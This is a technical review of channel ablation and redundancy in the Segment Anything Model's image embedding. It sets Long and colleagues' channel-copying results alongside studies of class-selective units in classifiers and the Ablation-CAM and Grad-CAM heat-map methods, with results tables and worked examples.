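Long and colleagues ran the search on nine datasets. The table shows their ViT-B results as mIoU in percent. For the last column, they first trained SAM's decoder on the dataset, with the encoder unchanged, and then measured how much replacing channels added.

| Dataset | Content | SAM | With copied channels | Gain | Gain after training the decoder |
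|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Everyday photographs | 41.20 | 51.31 | +10.11 | +1.24 |
| VOC | Everyday photographs | 38.88 | 56.33 | +17.45 | +1.45 |
| PerSeg | Everyday photographs | 50.60 | 71.68 | +21.08 | +0.20 |
| ISIC16 | Skin lesions | 57.33 | 65.21 | +7.88 | +0.84 |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound | 51.11 | 58.06 | +6.95 | +0.31 |
| KVASIR | Polyps | 55.84 | 63.08 | +7.24 | +1.67 |
| CAMO | Camouflaged objects | 44.96 | 48.10 | +3.14 | +1.25 |
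| COD10K | Camouflaged objects | 52.52 | 55.19 | +2.67 | +0.85 |
| CHAME | Camouflaged animals | 49.79 | 53.78 | +3.99 | +1.29 |
| Average | | 49.14 | 58.08 | +8.94 | +1.01 |

The method gains 21 points on PerSeg without changing any weights, ten times the gain from zeroing channel 216. It also works on other versions of the model. The average gain is 11.46 points for ViT-L and 5.14 for ViT-H, the two larger encoders, and between 5.32 and 8.34 for the four sizes of SAM 2. But on COCO, ViT-L gains 28.49 points and ViT-H only 7.62, and it isn't obvious why the largest encoder benefits so much less.

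The main results don't include a run that sets the "redundant" channels to zero instead of overwriting them with the "effective" ones. That control would show how much of the gain comes from removing the redundant channels and how much from using the effective ones twice. Moving the mask's cut-off away from 0 would be another useful control, because if the copied channels mainly raise or lower all the logits, a different cut-off might produce much of the same gain.

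Training the decoder alone, shown in the last column, raises PerSeg from 50.60 to 90.14 and the average over the nine datasets from 49.14 to 73.61. The decoder still receives all 256 original channels, including the ones that the search would overwrite. The embedding therefore already contained enough information for a score of 90, and the low starting score came largely from how the original decoder used it. The channels that the search would overwrite may still be unhelpful, and the trained decoder may have learned to ignore them, but replacing them once the decoder has adapted adds only 0.20 points on PerSeg.

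Long and colleagues take the remaining gains as a sign that redundancy persists after fine-tuning. They also applied the method to models tuned in other ways, with average gains between 0.51 and 4.43 points. SAM-PARSER, which trains only 512 parameters and started with the lowest score of all the tuned models, had the largest average gain. Its score on PerSeg rose from 55.82 to 70.29. Copying channels seems to help most where the decoder and the dataset are still badly matched.

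There are reasons to doubt that the search finds a fixed set of bad channels. In the 2025 version of the paper, Long and colleagues repeated it with more images:

| Encoder and dataset | Gain with 50 images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, COCO | +10.11 | +15.24 | +18.54 |
| ViT-B, BUSI | +6.95 | +6.98 | +8.67 |
| ViT-B, CAMO | +3.14 | +3.14 | +4.78 |
| ViT-L, COCO | +28.49 | +28.49 | +28.91 |
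| ViT-L, BUSI | +5.29 | +8.73 | +8.73 |
| ViT-L, CAMO | +1.26 | +3.58 | +4.76 |

For ViT-B on COCO, the gain nearly doubles when the search uses 200 images instead of 50, so the larger sample must have produced different and better pairs. The images used in the search therefore partly determine which channels count as redundant. For ViT-L on COCO, however, 50 images were almost enough. Repeating the search with several random samples of 50 images would show which pairs recur.

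The paper is also slightly unclear about which images were used to make the final choice. The 50 search images come from the training set, which should keep the search separate from the test. But Long and colleagues write that they evaluate the combinations of the top ten pairs "on the downstream dataset", and they use the same symbol for that dataset as for the search images. If the last step used test images, some of the gain would come from choosing the best of 1,023 combinations on the same images used to measure the gain.

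### A better outline or a different object

The comparisons with other tuning methods use point prompts, which can be ambiguous. A click on a shirt, for example, could be meant to select the shirt or the person wearing it. If SAM often returns a part when the ground truth is the whole object, anything that makes it return the whole object will raise the score, even if no outline becomes more precise.

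As a made-up example, suppose that a mask of the whole object has an IoU of 0.9 with the ground truth and a mask of one part has an IoU of 0.3. Each image whose mask switches from part to whole then gains 0.6. If 35% of the images switched, mIoU would rise by 21 points, the entire gain on PerSeg. If 3.5% switched, it would rise by 2.1 points, the gain from zeroing channel 216.

Several of the results fit this explanation. The gains are largest on everyday photographs, where objects tend to have obvious parts, and smaller on lesions, polyps and camouflaged animals. Long and colleagues instead think the method works better on images like the ones SAM was trained on. The gains also mostly vanish once the decoder has been trained on the dataset, which would teach it which kind of mask the annotators wanted. In heat maps of the encoder's last layer, Long and colleagues saw scattered responses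 on the object before the replacement and fuller coverage afterwards on the natural and camouflage images. On the medical image, the response shrank from almost the whole picture to the target.

They also tried the method on DINOv2, an image encoder that takes no prompts, and its image classification accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points. We would expect a small gain like this if ambiguous prompts caused most of SAM's gains. But the comparison is weak evidence because the model, task and measure are all different. DINOv2's depth estimates also improved more noticeably, with the mean squared error falling from 0.225 to 0.209 for the smaller of two versions.

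None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A test would need little more than the stored embeddings. For each image, the experimenter would record all three of SAM's candidate masks before and after copying the channels, and note which one fits the ground truth best. If the best candidate was already good before the copying but SAM ranked it second or third, the copying changed which object SAM selected. If the best candidate improved, the copying changed the outline or produced an object that was missing from all three original masks. Another check would be to repeat the search with box prompts, which leave less doubt about the object's extent.

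The same doubt applies to single channels. Channel 216 might be harmful when the user clicks on a small part but wants something larger, and useful when the user wants only that part. Finding out would require ranking the channels for several prompts on the same photograph, not averaging over a dataset.

### "Semantic" and "edge" channels

Long and colleagues found that, in the best pairs, the maps of the effective channels had clearer structures, edges and textures, while those of the redundant channels were blurred and noisy. Some channels played the same role on natural, medical and camouflage images. Channel 19 was consistently effective, and channels 20, 98, 162 and 226 were consistently redundant.

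For channel 19, this agrees with the zeroing experiment, where removing it lowered the score by 2.2 points. The other four channels aren't in the zeroing table, so there is no published figure for the effect of zeroing them. A blurred map could still be useful. A channel that is high over the middle of an object and fades towards its border would look vague, but the decoder could use it to decide which side of an edge belongs to the mask. The channel numbers also apply only to one trained encoder, since training gives ViT-L and SAM 2 their own channels in their own order.

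The 2025 version also labels individual channels. Long and colleagues write, in describing a figure with three example maps, that one channel emphasises an object's edges and another focuses on "semantic features". The main text of the 2026 version no longer includes this figure. In computer vision, "semantic" usually refers to what kind of thing an object is, such as a dog or a chair, and there is good evidence that SAM's features contain little of that information.

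In *There is no SAMantics!*, Espinosa, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how well the features of four image encoders separate classes of objects. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier's top answer was right for 11.06% of the images with SAM's features and 23.16% with SAM 2's. It was right for 73.92% with features from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and 77.43% with those from DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

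Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so SAM's features do contain some information about classes, but that information seems hard to use. In a second experiment, Espinosa and colleagues kept SAM frozen and trained an additional network to find objects of the same class as one in a reference image. The masks had an average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 100) of 21.2 on classes the network was trained on and 6.9 on new classes. When they plotted the features, objects of the same class formed groups after the newly trained layers but not in SAM's own output. They conclude that SAM mainly represents "objectness" and boundaries.

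The label "edge" fits this well. The "semantic" channel more likely responds across the inside of any object, whatever it is. That would look semantic on a photograph of a dog, because the channel would respond to the dog and not the background. To justify the name, the channel would have to respond strongly to dogs and only weakly to chairs and cars, which a few example maps can't show. Still, the classifier results describe the embedding as a whole, so they don't rule out a single channel that responds to one class. They also come from labels for whole photographs, while a channel of SAM's embedding describes small regions.

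### Redundancy in other systems built on SAM

A year before the channel search, Xu and Chen (2024) found in *NubbleDrop* that zeroing channels can improve segmentation. They worked with Matcher, a method that takes one reference image with a marked object and tries to find the same kind of object in a new image. Matcher compares patches of the two images, using features from an encoder such as DINOv2, and places prompts for SAM where the patches match. Xu and Chen noticed that a few channels with very large values can dominate this comparison, so they set a small random selection of channels to zero in both images.

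With DINOv2's features, mIoU rose from 52.1 to 53.5 on COCO-20ⁱ, a version of COCO for this task, and from 33.7 to 34.0 on the harder LVIS-92ⁱ. On PASCAL-Part, where the targets are parts of objects, it fell from 42.9 to 42.8. The older encoder ResNet50 had the largest gain, from 18.59 to 22.75 on COCO-20ⁱ. Xu and Chen call the improvement "not very significant".

These zeros are not applied to SAM's embedding, where zeros have a different effect. Matcher measures similarity by multiplying the two patches' values channel by channel and adding up the products, so a channel that is zero in both patches adds nothing to the sum. The method is an early example of channel removal helping, but because it selects channels at random, it doesn't identify which ones were misleading.

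In *Pruning of MedSAM's ViT-B Encoder Across Medical Imaging Modalities*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Alberts (2026) asked how much of the whole encoder is redundant. MedSAM is a version of SAM that other researchers trained further on about 1.6 million medical image-mask pairs, and it takes only boxes as prompts. Alberts trained it again on seven datasets while penalising large weights, then removed the weakest weights or units. One model, with 72.49% of its prunable encoder weights set to zero, averaged a Dice score of 91.52% over eleven test sets. Another lost 91.7% of the prunable weights as complete units, including 11 of the 12 attention heads in every transformer block, and still scored 89.76%. For comparison, Alberts took a model trained without the penalty and deleted its transformer blocks altogether.

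The median Dice scores, in percent, differ greatly between targets:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Foetal head | Optic cup | Lungs | Glands (second test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 93.74 | 98.16 | 84.88 | 98.29 | 90.95 |
| 72% of weights set to zero | 93.74 | 97.82 | 86.92 | 97.57 | 91.43 |
| 92% removed as complete units | 15.82 | 98.05 | 87.96 | 96.74 | 82.35 |
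| No transformer blocks | 8.59 | 93.07 | 80.06 | 54.84 | 80.46 |

Without any transformer blocks, the model can still outline a foetal head with a score of 93. Its predicted masks fill the box with a single rounded shape, which is close to the shape of a foetal head in a tight box. When it segments lungs, it merges the two into one mass and the score falls to 55. Alberts concludes that redundancy depends on the evaluation and isn't a fixed property of the model. Similarly, a channel that can be zeroed with no effect on a round object in a tight box might still be essential for a ring or for a shape in two pieces.

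The percentages don't apply to the 256 channels of SAM's embedding, because Alberts removed weights and units inside the transformer blocks and left the embedding at full width. The network could also adapt during the penalised training, which it can't do in an ablation. Each setting was trained only once, and the results varied irregularly across settings. A weaker penalty on whole units sometimes removed more of them than a stronger one.

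## Small average losses and large losses for particular classes

The unchanged average score after ablating channel 6 of SAM's embedding may hide changes in individual masks. Research on image classifiers had the same problem in 2018. One group found that the channels most tuned to a single class were no more important to a network than other channels. A second group then measured accuracy for each class and found large losses that the average had hidden.

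### Memorising and generalising networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern. Removing a random unit should therefore be more likely to damage a network that memorises. (They use "unit" for a whole channel in a convolutional network and for a single neuron in a network without channels.)

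To test this, they shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data. A network can get shuffled labels right only by memorising them. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Then they set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner.

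The pattern also held for networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 models with varied training settings, resistance to ablation and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914.

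They replaced ablated channels with zero because this did less damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than using each channel's average map. In Li and Janson's experiments on GPT-2, zeroing did more damage than using the mean. This is probably partly because channels in the CIFAR-10 networks can't go below zero and are often at zero, so zero was a common value during training.

### Selective units and average damage

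Morcos and colleagues also tested a common assumption, that a unit which responds mainly to one class must be important. They measured class selectivity with an index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

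They then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss on the test set. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relationship with this increase (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to increase the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

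Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining a network through them could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A channel that responds to wheels, for example, could have a low selectivity index because cars, buses and bicycles all excite it.

### Measuring the damage class by class

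The loss on a whole test set is an average over its classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but measured each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They silenced one channel at a time, without retraining, and tested the network on held-out images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places.

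If $d_{k,c}$ is the accuracy that class $c$ loses when channel $k$ is removed, and there are $C$ classes with equally many test images, the two measures they compared are

$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} d_{k,c}, \qquad \text{maximum class drop} = \max_c \, d_{k,c}.$$

One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues plotted every channel in three layers, and no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by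 over 10 points.

The number of classes explains much of the gap between the average loss and the losses for particular classes. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms total 38 points, or 0.1 points when averaged over 365 classes. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, the average would fall by only 0.27 points on Places and 0.1 on ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point instead to gains in other classes that offset the losses. Zhou and colleagues saw only slight gains, in classes with no obvious connection to the ablated channel.

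The maximum class drop should be interpreted carefully because it is the largest of hundreds of numbers, some of which will be large by chance. With 200 test images per class, a 23-point drop is a net loss of 46 images, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With ImageNet's 50 images per class, a 10-point drop is a net loss of only five images.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control for this problem. They randomly rotated a layer's channels so that each new coordinate mixed all of them, then zeroed one coordinate and rotated back. The largest drop for any class was smaller when they removed these random mixtures than when they removed real channels. They searched for the worst-hit class in the same way in both cases, so the search alone can't explain the difference.

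The researchers also removed several channels one after another, each time picking the one whose removal lowered a chosen class's score the most. On average across all the Places classes, removing five channels lowered the chosen class's score by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

### Why both findings can be true

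Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective channels tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But it also tends to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class most affected.

Suppose that removing channel A lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 50 points and affects nothing else, while removing channel B lowers accuracy on each of the 365 classes by one point. Average accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by 1 point without B. Judged by the average alone, B seems about seven times as important as A, although A matters far more for recognising bedrooms.

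So the measurements in the earlier paper are still valid, but they don't show that studying selective channels is misleading. Selectivity is only a rough guide to which class ablation will harm most. Given a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, a simple classifier correctly predicted the most harmed class for 38% of the channels in networks it hadn't been trained on, which is far better than guessing. Leavitt and Morcos also note that the most harmed class isn't always the one for which the channel is most selective.

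Training also affects how specialised the channels are. Zhou and colleagues found smaller maximum class drops in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images. Dropout on whole channels, which switches off a random half of them at each training step, had an even stronger effect in the layer where they applied it. It spread the information about each class over many channels and lowered accuracy by two points.

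When there are few classes, a large loss in one class has more effect on the average. Meyes and colleagues removed units from a network that classifies digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, but accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of four of the ten digits and by less than 10 on four others. Removing a different unit affected almost only the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Removing a third unit raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, while overall accuracy fell by 25.4. They also found class-specific losses and gains in the much larger VGG-19 when they removed groups of similar filters.

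### What the important channels respond to

Zhou and colleagues described channels as responding to beds or waterfalls after looking at the images that excited them most. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, assigned such labels systematically. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places, in four steps:

1. Run the network on many images and find the threshold that a channel exceeds at only 1% of all image locations.
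2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Have a separate segmentation network mark the regions that contain each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours.
4. Compute the IoU between the channel's region and each concept's region over the whole image set, and give the channel the label of the best match.

One of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes, although none of the training labels named them. Its IoU was only 9%. The method itself partly limits the score, because the channel's region covers 1% of all locations. Even if that region lay entirely inside a concept covering 5% of them, the IoU would be only 20%. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. However, an independent test on ImageNet photographs supported the aeroplane label.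 A simple threshold on this channel separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bau and colleagues then removed each channel in turn to find the ones that mattered most for each scene. For ski resorts, the top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they set groups of channels to zero:

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
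|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

Unlike the other column, the ski resort column gives accuracy on a two-way test, ski resort or not, in which each class counts for half the score. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. These scores aren't comparable with the class accuracies of Zhou and colleagues.

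The result extends beyond ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important channels for each scene class, accuracy in the two-way test fell to 53.0% on average. They ranked the channels on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the drop doesn't come from picking channels whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on the test images.

The channels that best matched a concept also tended to be important for many scene classes. This fits the caveat about features in the 2018 paper. A selectivity index based on scene classes would underrate a snow detector, for example, because it can matter for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths.

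Bau and colleagues also removed channels from a network that generates pictures of churches. Its output is an image, which makes it closer to a segmentation model in one respect. Zeroing the 20 channels that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels but left the buildings intact. Where a tree disappeared, the network filled in the wall behind it.

### An adversarial attack seen through its channels

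Bau and colleagues also used the ranking to examine an adversarial attack. They took a photograph that VGG-16 correctly classified as a ski resort and computed a tiny change to its pixels that made the network label it a bedroom. The change reduced activity in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It increased activity in the channels important for bedrooms, including detectors for beds, heads and sofas, at places where the photograph contained none of these.

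The attack was repeated on 1,000 images with various wrong labels as targets. On average, the channels that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes. The attack had therefore changed which objects the network detected before the network's final step.

This part of the work observes the channels without ablating them. An attack that moves an image from one class to another has to change something those classes depend on, so it will probably change some of the important channels. To test whether the attack works by changing these channels, an experimenter could run the network on the altered photograph, restore the original values of the top few channels and see whether the ski resort label returns. As a control, they could restore an equal number of random channels instead.

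### Later evidence from classifiers and other models

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding of Zhou and colleagues. Melander and colleagues estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top class, then looked for groups of channels that acted together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the groups most closely linked to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognizing a class when they were selected by estimated contribution rather than by activity. That may help explain why selectivity, which is computed from activity alone, is such a rough guide.

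The effect also appears outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies 22 neurons in an audio model that are shared by angry and happy speech. Switching them off lowered accuracy on those two emotions, with only minor changes for the others, while switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

The claim that no single unit matters much overall has held up less well. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. Masking five neurons in the language model made it return empty answers for all ten kinds of object they tested. Damaging the vision components worsened its understanding of images but did not cause this collapse. Because the critical neurons were in the language model, the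 finding is a warning about large models in general but not evidence that SAM's image embedding has a channel this important.

Small effects are also harder to interpret than they seemed in 2018 because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, other units may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a language model. Ablating a single unit that distinguished function words (such as "the") from content words hardly changed the model's predictions. Removing the same distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

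Leavitt and Morcos tested the separate question of whether a network needs to learn selective units at all by penalising selectivity during training. A ResNet18 trained this way on a smaller version of ImageNet gained over two points of accuracy. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, kept its accuracy with selectivity reduced by a factor of 2.5.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of class-selective channels depends on the training stage and the layer. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first few rounds of training, then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it from the start hurt the finished network, but suppressing it from the fifth round onwards made little difference. In the trained network, removing selective channels did less damage than removing random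 ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage, even to average accuracy, in the last group of layers. This revises the 2018 finding of no relationship in the later layers.

### The same problem in segmentation

SAM doesn't sort objects into classes, so these results about class-selective channels don't apply to it directly. But a small average loss can still include a large loss on particular prompts. Suppose a channel matters for only one prompt in 100, and zeroing it lowers that mask's IoU from 0.8 to 0. The mIoU then falls by 0.8 points, which is less than any of the non-zero changes in the five-channel table for PerSeg, even though the user who gave that prompt no longer gets a usable mask.

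Per-class results for single channels seem to be rare in segmentation, but Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found a comparable effect for parts of an image. They studied DeepLabv3, a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. To find channels that encode position, they fed it each image and its mirror image and ranked 2,048 channels by how much their average activity changed. They then set the top channels to zero and compared the result with zeroing random ones:

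| Channels zeroed | mIoU, position channels (%) | mIoU, random channels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

They also ranked channels by how much more active they were when pedestrians stood on the left. Zeroing the top ten lowered the mIoU on the left half of the images by 0.6 points, while zeroing the top ten for the right lowered it by only 0.08. The effect of removing ten of the 2,048 channels is small, but it grew as they removed more. A score for the whole image would have combined the two halves.

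For SAM, an experimenter could group the prompts by the kind of object, its size or shape, and whether the user gave a click or a box, then report each channel's average loss and its largest loss in any group. The groups should be large enough that a few odd masks can't produce the largest loss. It would also be sensible to pick the worst-hit group using half of the images and measure its loss on the other half.

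## Turning channel effects into a heat map

A ranking of SAM's 256 channels doesn't show where in the photograph the top channels are active. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, combined importance and location in one picture. CAM stands for class activation mapping, a family of methods that colour an image by how much each region contributed to a classifier's score for a label. Ablation-CAM gets its weights by removing channels:

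1. Run the network and record the score $y$ of the chosen class.
2. Set channel $k$ of a late convolutional layer to zero and record the new score $y^{(k)}$.
3. Divide the drop by the original score to get the channel's weight, $w_k = (y - y^{(k)})/y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every channel in the layer.
5. Multiply each channel's original map $A^k$ by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero: $H = \max\big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\big)$.
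6. Enlarge $H$ to the size of the image.

A weight of 0.6 means removing the channel lowers the score by 60%. All the weights for an image have the same divisor, the original score, so as long as that score is positive, the division changes the scale of the heat map but not its pattern.

For example, a toy classifier might have two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Its score is 6 plus the total of channel A minus half the total of channel B.

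```
channel A    channel B    weighted sum    heat map

4  0         0  0         2.4   0         2.4  0
2  0         1  3         1.0  -0.6       1.0  0
```

The totals are 6 and 4, so the score is 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. Without A it falls to 4, which gives A a weight of 0.6. Without B it rises to 12, so B has a weight of −0.2. The heat map is brightest at the top left, where A is strongest. The bottom right corner is dark because only B is active there, and B lowers the class score.

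### Gradients instead of removals

Ablation-CAM is a variant of an older and cheaper method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed the weights from gradients, which describe the score's response to a tiny change. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the channel's $Z$ locations,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

and then builds the heat map in the same way. In the toy classifier the weights are 1 for A and −0.5 for B. The heat map has 4 at the top left and 1.5 at the bottom left, almost the same pattern as before.

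The two methods agree here because the score is a weighted sum of the channels' totals. A channel's ablation weight is then its gradient weight times its total, divided by the score (for A, 1 × 6/10 = 0.6). Ablation-CAM therefore gives some extra weight to very active channels.

They can disagree completely if the score saturates, meaning that it levels off as a channel's activity grows. Suppose the same two channels, with totals $t_A = 6$ and $t_B = 4$, feed a different score:

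$$y = 10\,(1 - e^{-t_A}) + 0.1\,t_B \approx 9.98 + 0.40.$$

Almost all of the score comes from A. But the first term is so close to its ceiling of 10 that a small change in A barely affects the score. The gradient for A is only 10e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.025, while the gradient for B is 0.1.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Top left | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
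| Ablation-CAM | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 0.12 |

Grad-CAM's brightest spot is at the bottom right, where only the unimportant channel is active. But complete removal can still miss redundant channels. If either of two channels alone could raise the score to its maximum, both get weights near zero.

Ablation-CAM takes more computation than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, while Ablation-CAM needs k + 1 forward passes for k channels, as He, Pan and Yao note in *CF-CAM* (2025). That is 513 passes for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For SAM's embedding, the decoder runs used to rank the channels are enough.

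To compare the two methods, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) kept only the pixels under the brightest part of each heat map and measured how much confidence the network lost. A smaller loss suggests that the map found the pixels that mattered. The table gives the average loss in percent on ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9 | 43.4 |
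| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.2 | 81.3 |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0 | 31.7 |

We would expect the near-tie on ResNet-50 because that network averages each channel and feeds the averages straight into the class scores, much like the first toy classifier. VGG-16 and AlexNet have more layers between the channels and the class scores, and saturation can occur in those layers.

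AlexNet loses three quarters of its confidence even when half of the image is left visible. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet being a weaker network. The drop also means that the test partly measures how a network responds to a mostly blank picture, so scores are only comparable between methods tested on the same network with the same number of pixels. Grad-CAM++, a later gradient method, had beaten Grad-CAM in a test where it kept a larger area of the image. When 20% of the pixels were kept on VGG-16, confidence fell by 61.3% with Grad-CAM++ and by 41.5% with Ablation-CAM.

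### From a class score to a mask

A segmentation network gives a score to every pixel, so there is no single class score to divide by. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM by choosing a pixel or a region of the output and explaining the scores there. The same idea works for ablation. With $D(E,p)$ again standing for the decoder's grid of mask logits and $R$ for the chosen region,

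$$y_R = \sum_{i \in R} D_i(E,p), \qquad w_k = \frac{y_R - y_R^{(k)}}{|y_R|}.$$

The heat map depends on the choice of region. If $R$ is the original mask, the map shows what supports the mask as a whole, and if $R$ is a patch of background that SAM wrongly included, it shows what supports the mistake. The region has to stay the same through all the ablations, even if the mask shrinks. The absolute value bars around $y_R$ are added to the original formula because background pixels have negative logits, so a region with a lot of background can have a negative total. Dividing by that total would flip the sign of every weight.

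SAM's embedding causes another sign problem because its channels can be negative, unlike those in the networks that Desai and Ramaswamy tested. If a channel is −3 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and those negative values raise the decoder's score for the object, zeroing the channel lowers the score, so its weight is positive. Multiplying that weight by −3 gives a negative result, and the last step of the method erases the object from the heat map. Grad-CAM avoids this error because the gradient is also negative and the two signs cancel. A simple repair for Ablation-CAM is to plot the channel's distance from its replacement value at each location instead of the value itself.

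Two groups have tested Ablation-CAM on segmentation networks and got opposite results. In *Deep Learning for Precision Agriculture*, Rogers, Zebin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find lettuces and weeds in trays and to recognise which ones a robot had sprayed. They made a separate heat map for each class, such as sprayed chickweed, and compared Ablation-CAM with Score-CAM. Score-CAM multiplies the input image by each channel's enlarged map and bases that channel's weight on the resulting score.

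Their test has two halves. In "deletion", they blanked the image 1% at a time, starting with the brightest part of the heat map, and tracked the network's confidence. In "insertion", they started from a blank image and added the brightest parts first. Confidence should fall quickly in the first case and rise quickly in the second, so a good map has a much higher average confidence under insertion than under deletion. The table shows the difference in percentage points for each network's normal output:

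| Network | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, EfficientNet-B0 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNetV3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet50 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| FCN, EfficientNet-B0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| FCN, MobileNetV3 | 2.0 | 0 or less |
| FCN, ResNet50 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Ablation-CAM performs best on four of the six networks. Rogers and colleagues also tested three alternative outputs per network. Across all 24 combinations of network and output, Ablation-CAM failed to reach a positive difference in one and Score-CAM in six. The evidence is limited because the test set has only 16 images. The Ablation-CAM figures for the first two FCN networks are also identical for all four outputs, which may be a copying error.

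*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) compared heat-map methods on a single trained network, which finds the tip of a growing crack from measurements of how a metal sheet deforms. Grad-CAM and related gradient methods did significantly better than Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and a third gradient-free method on deletion, insertion and how little of the input the network needs to recover its mask.

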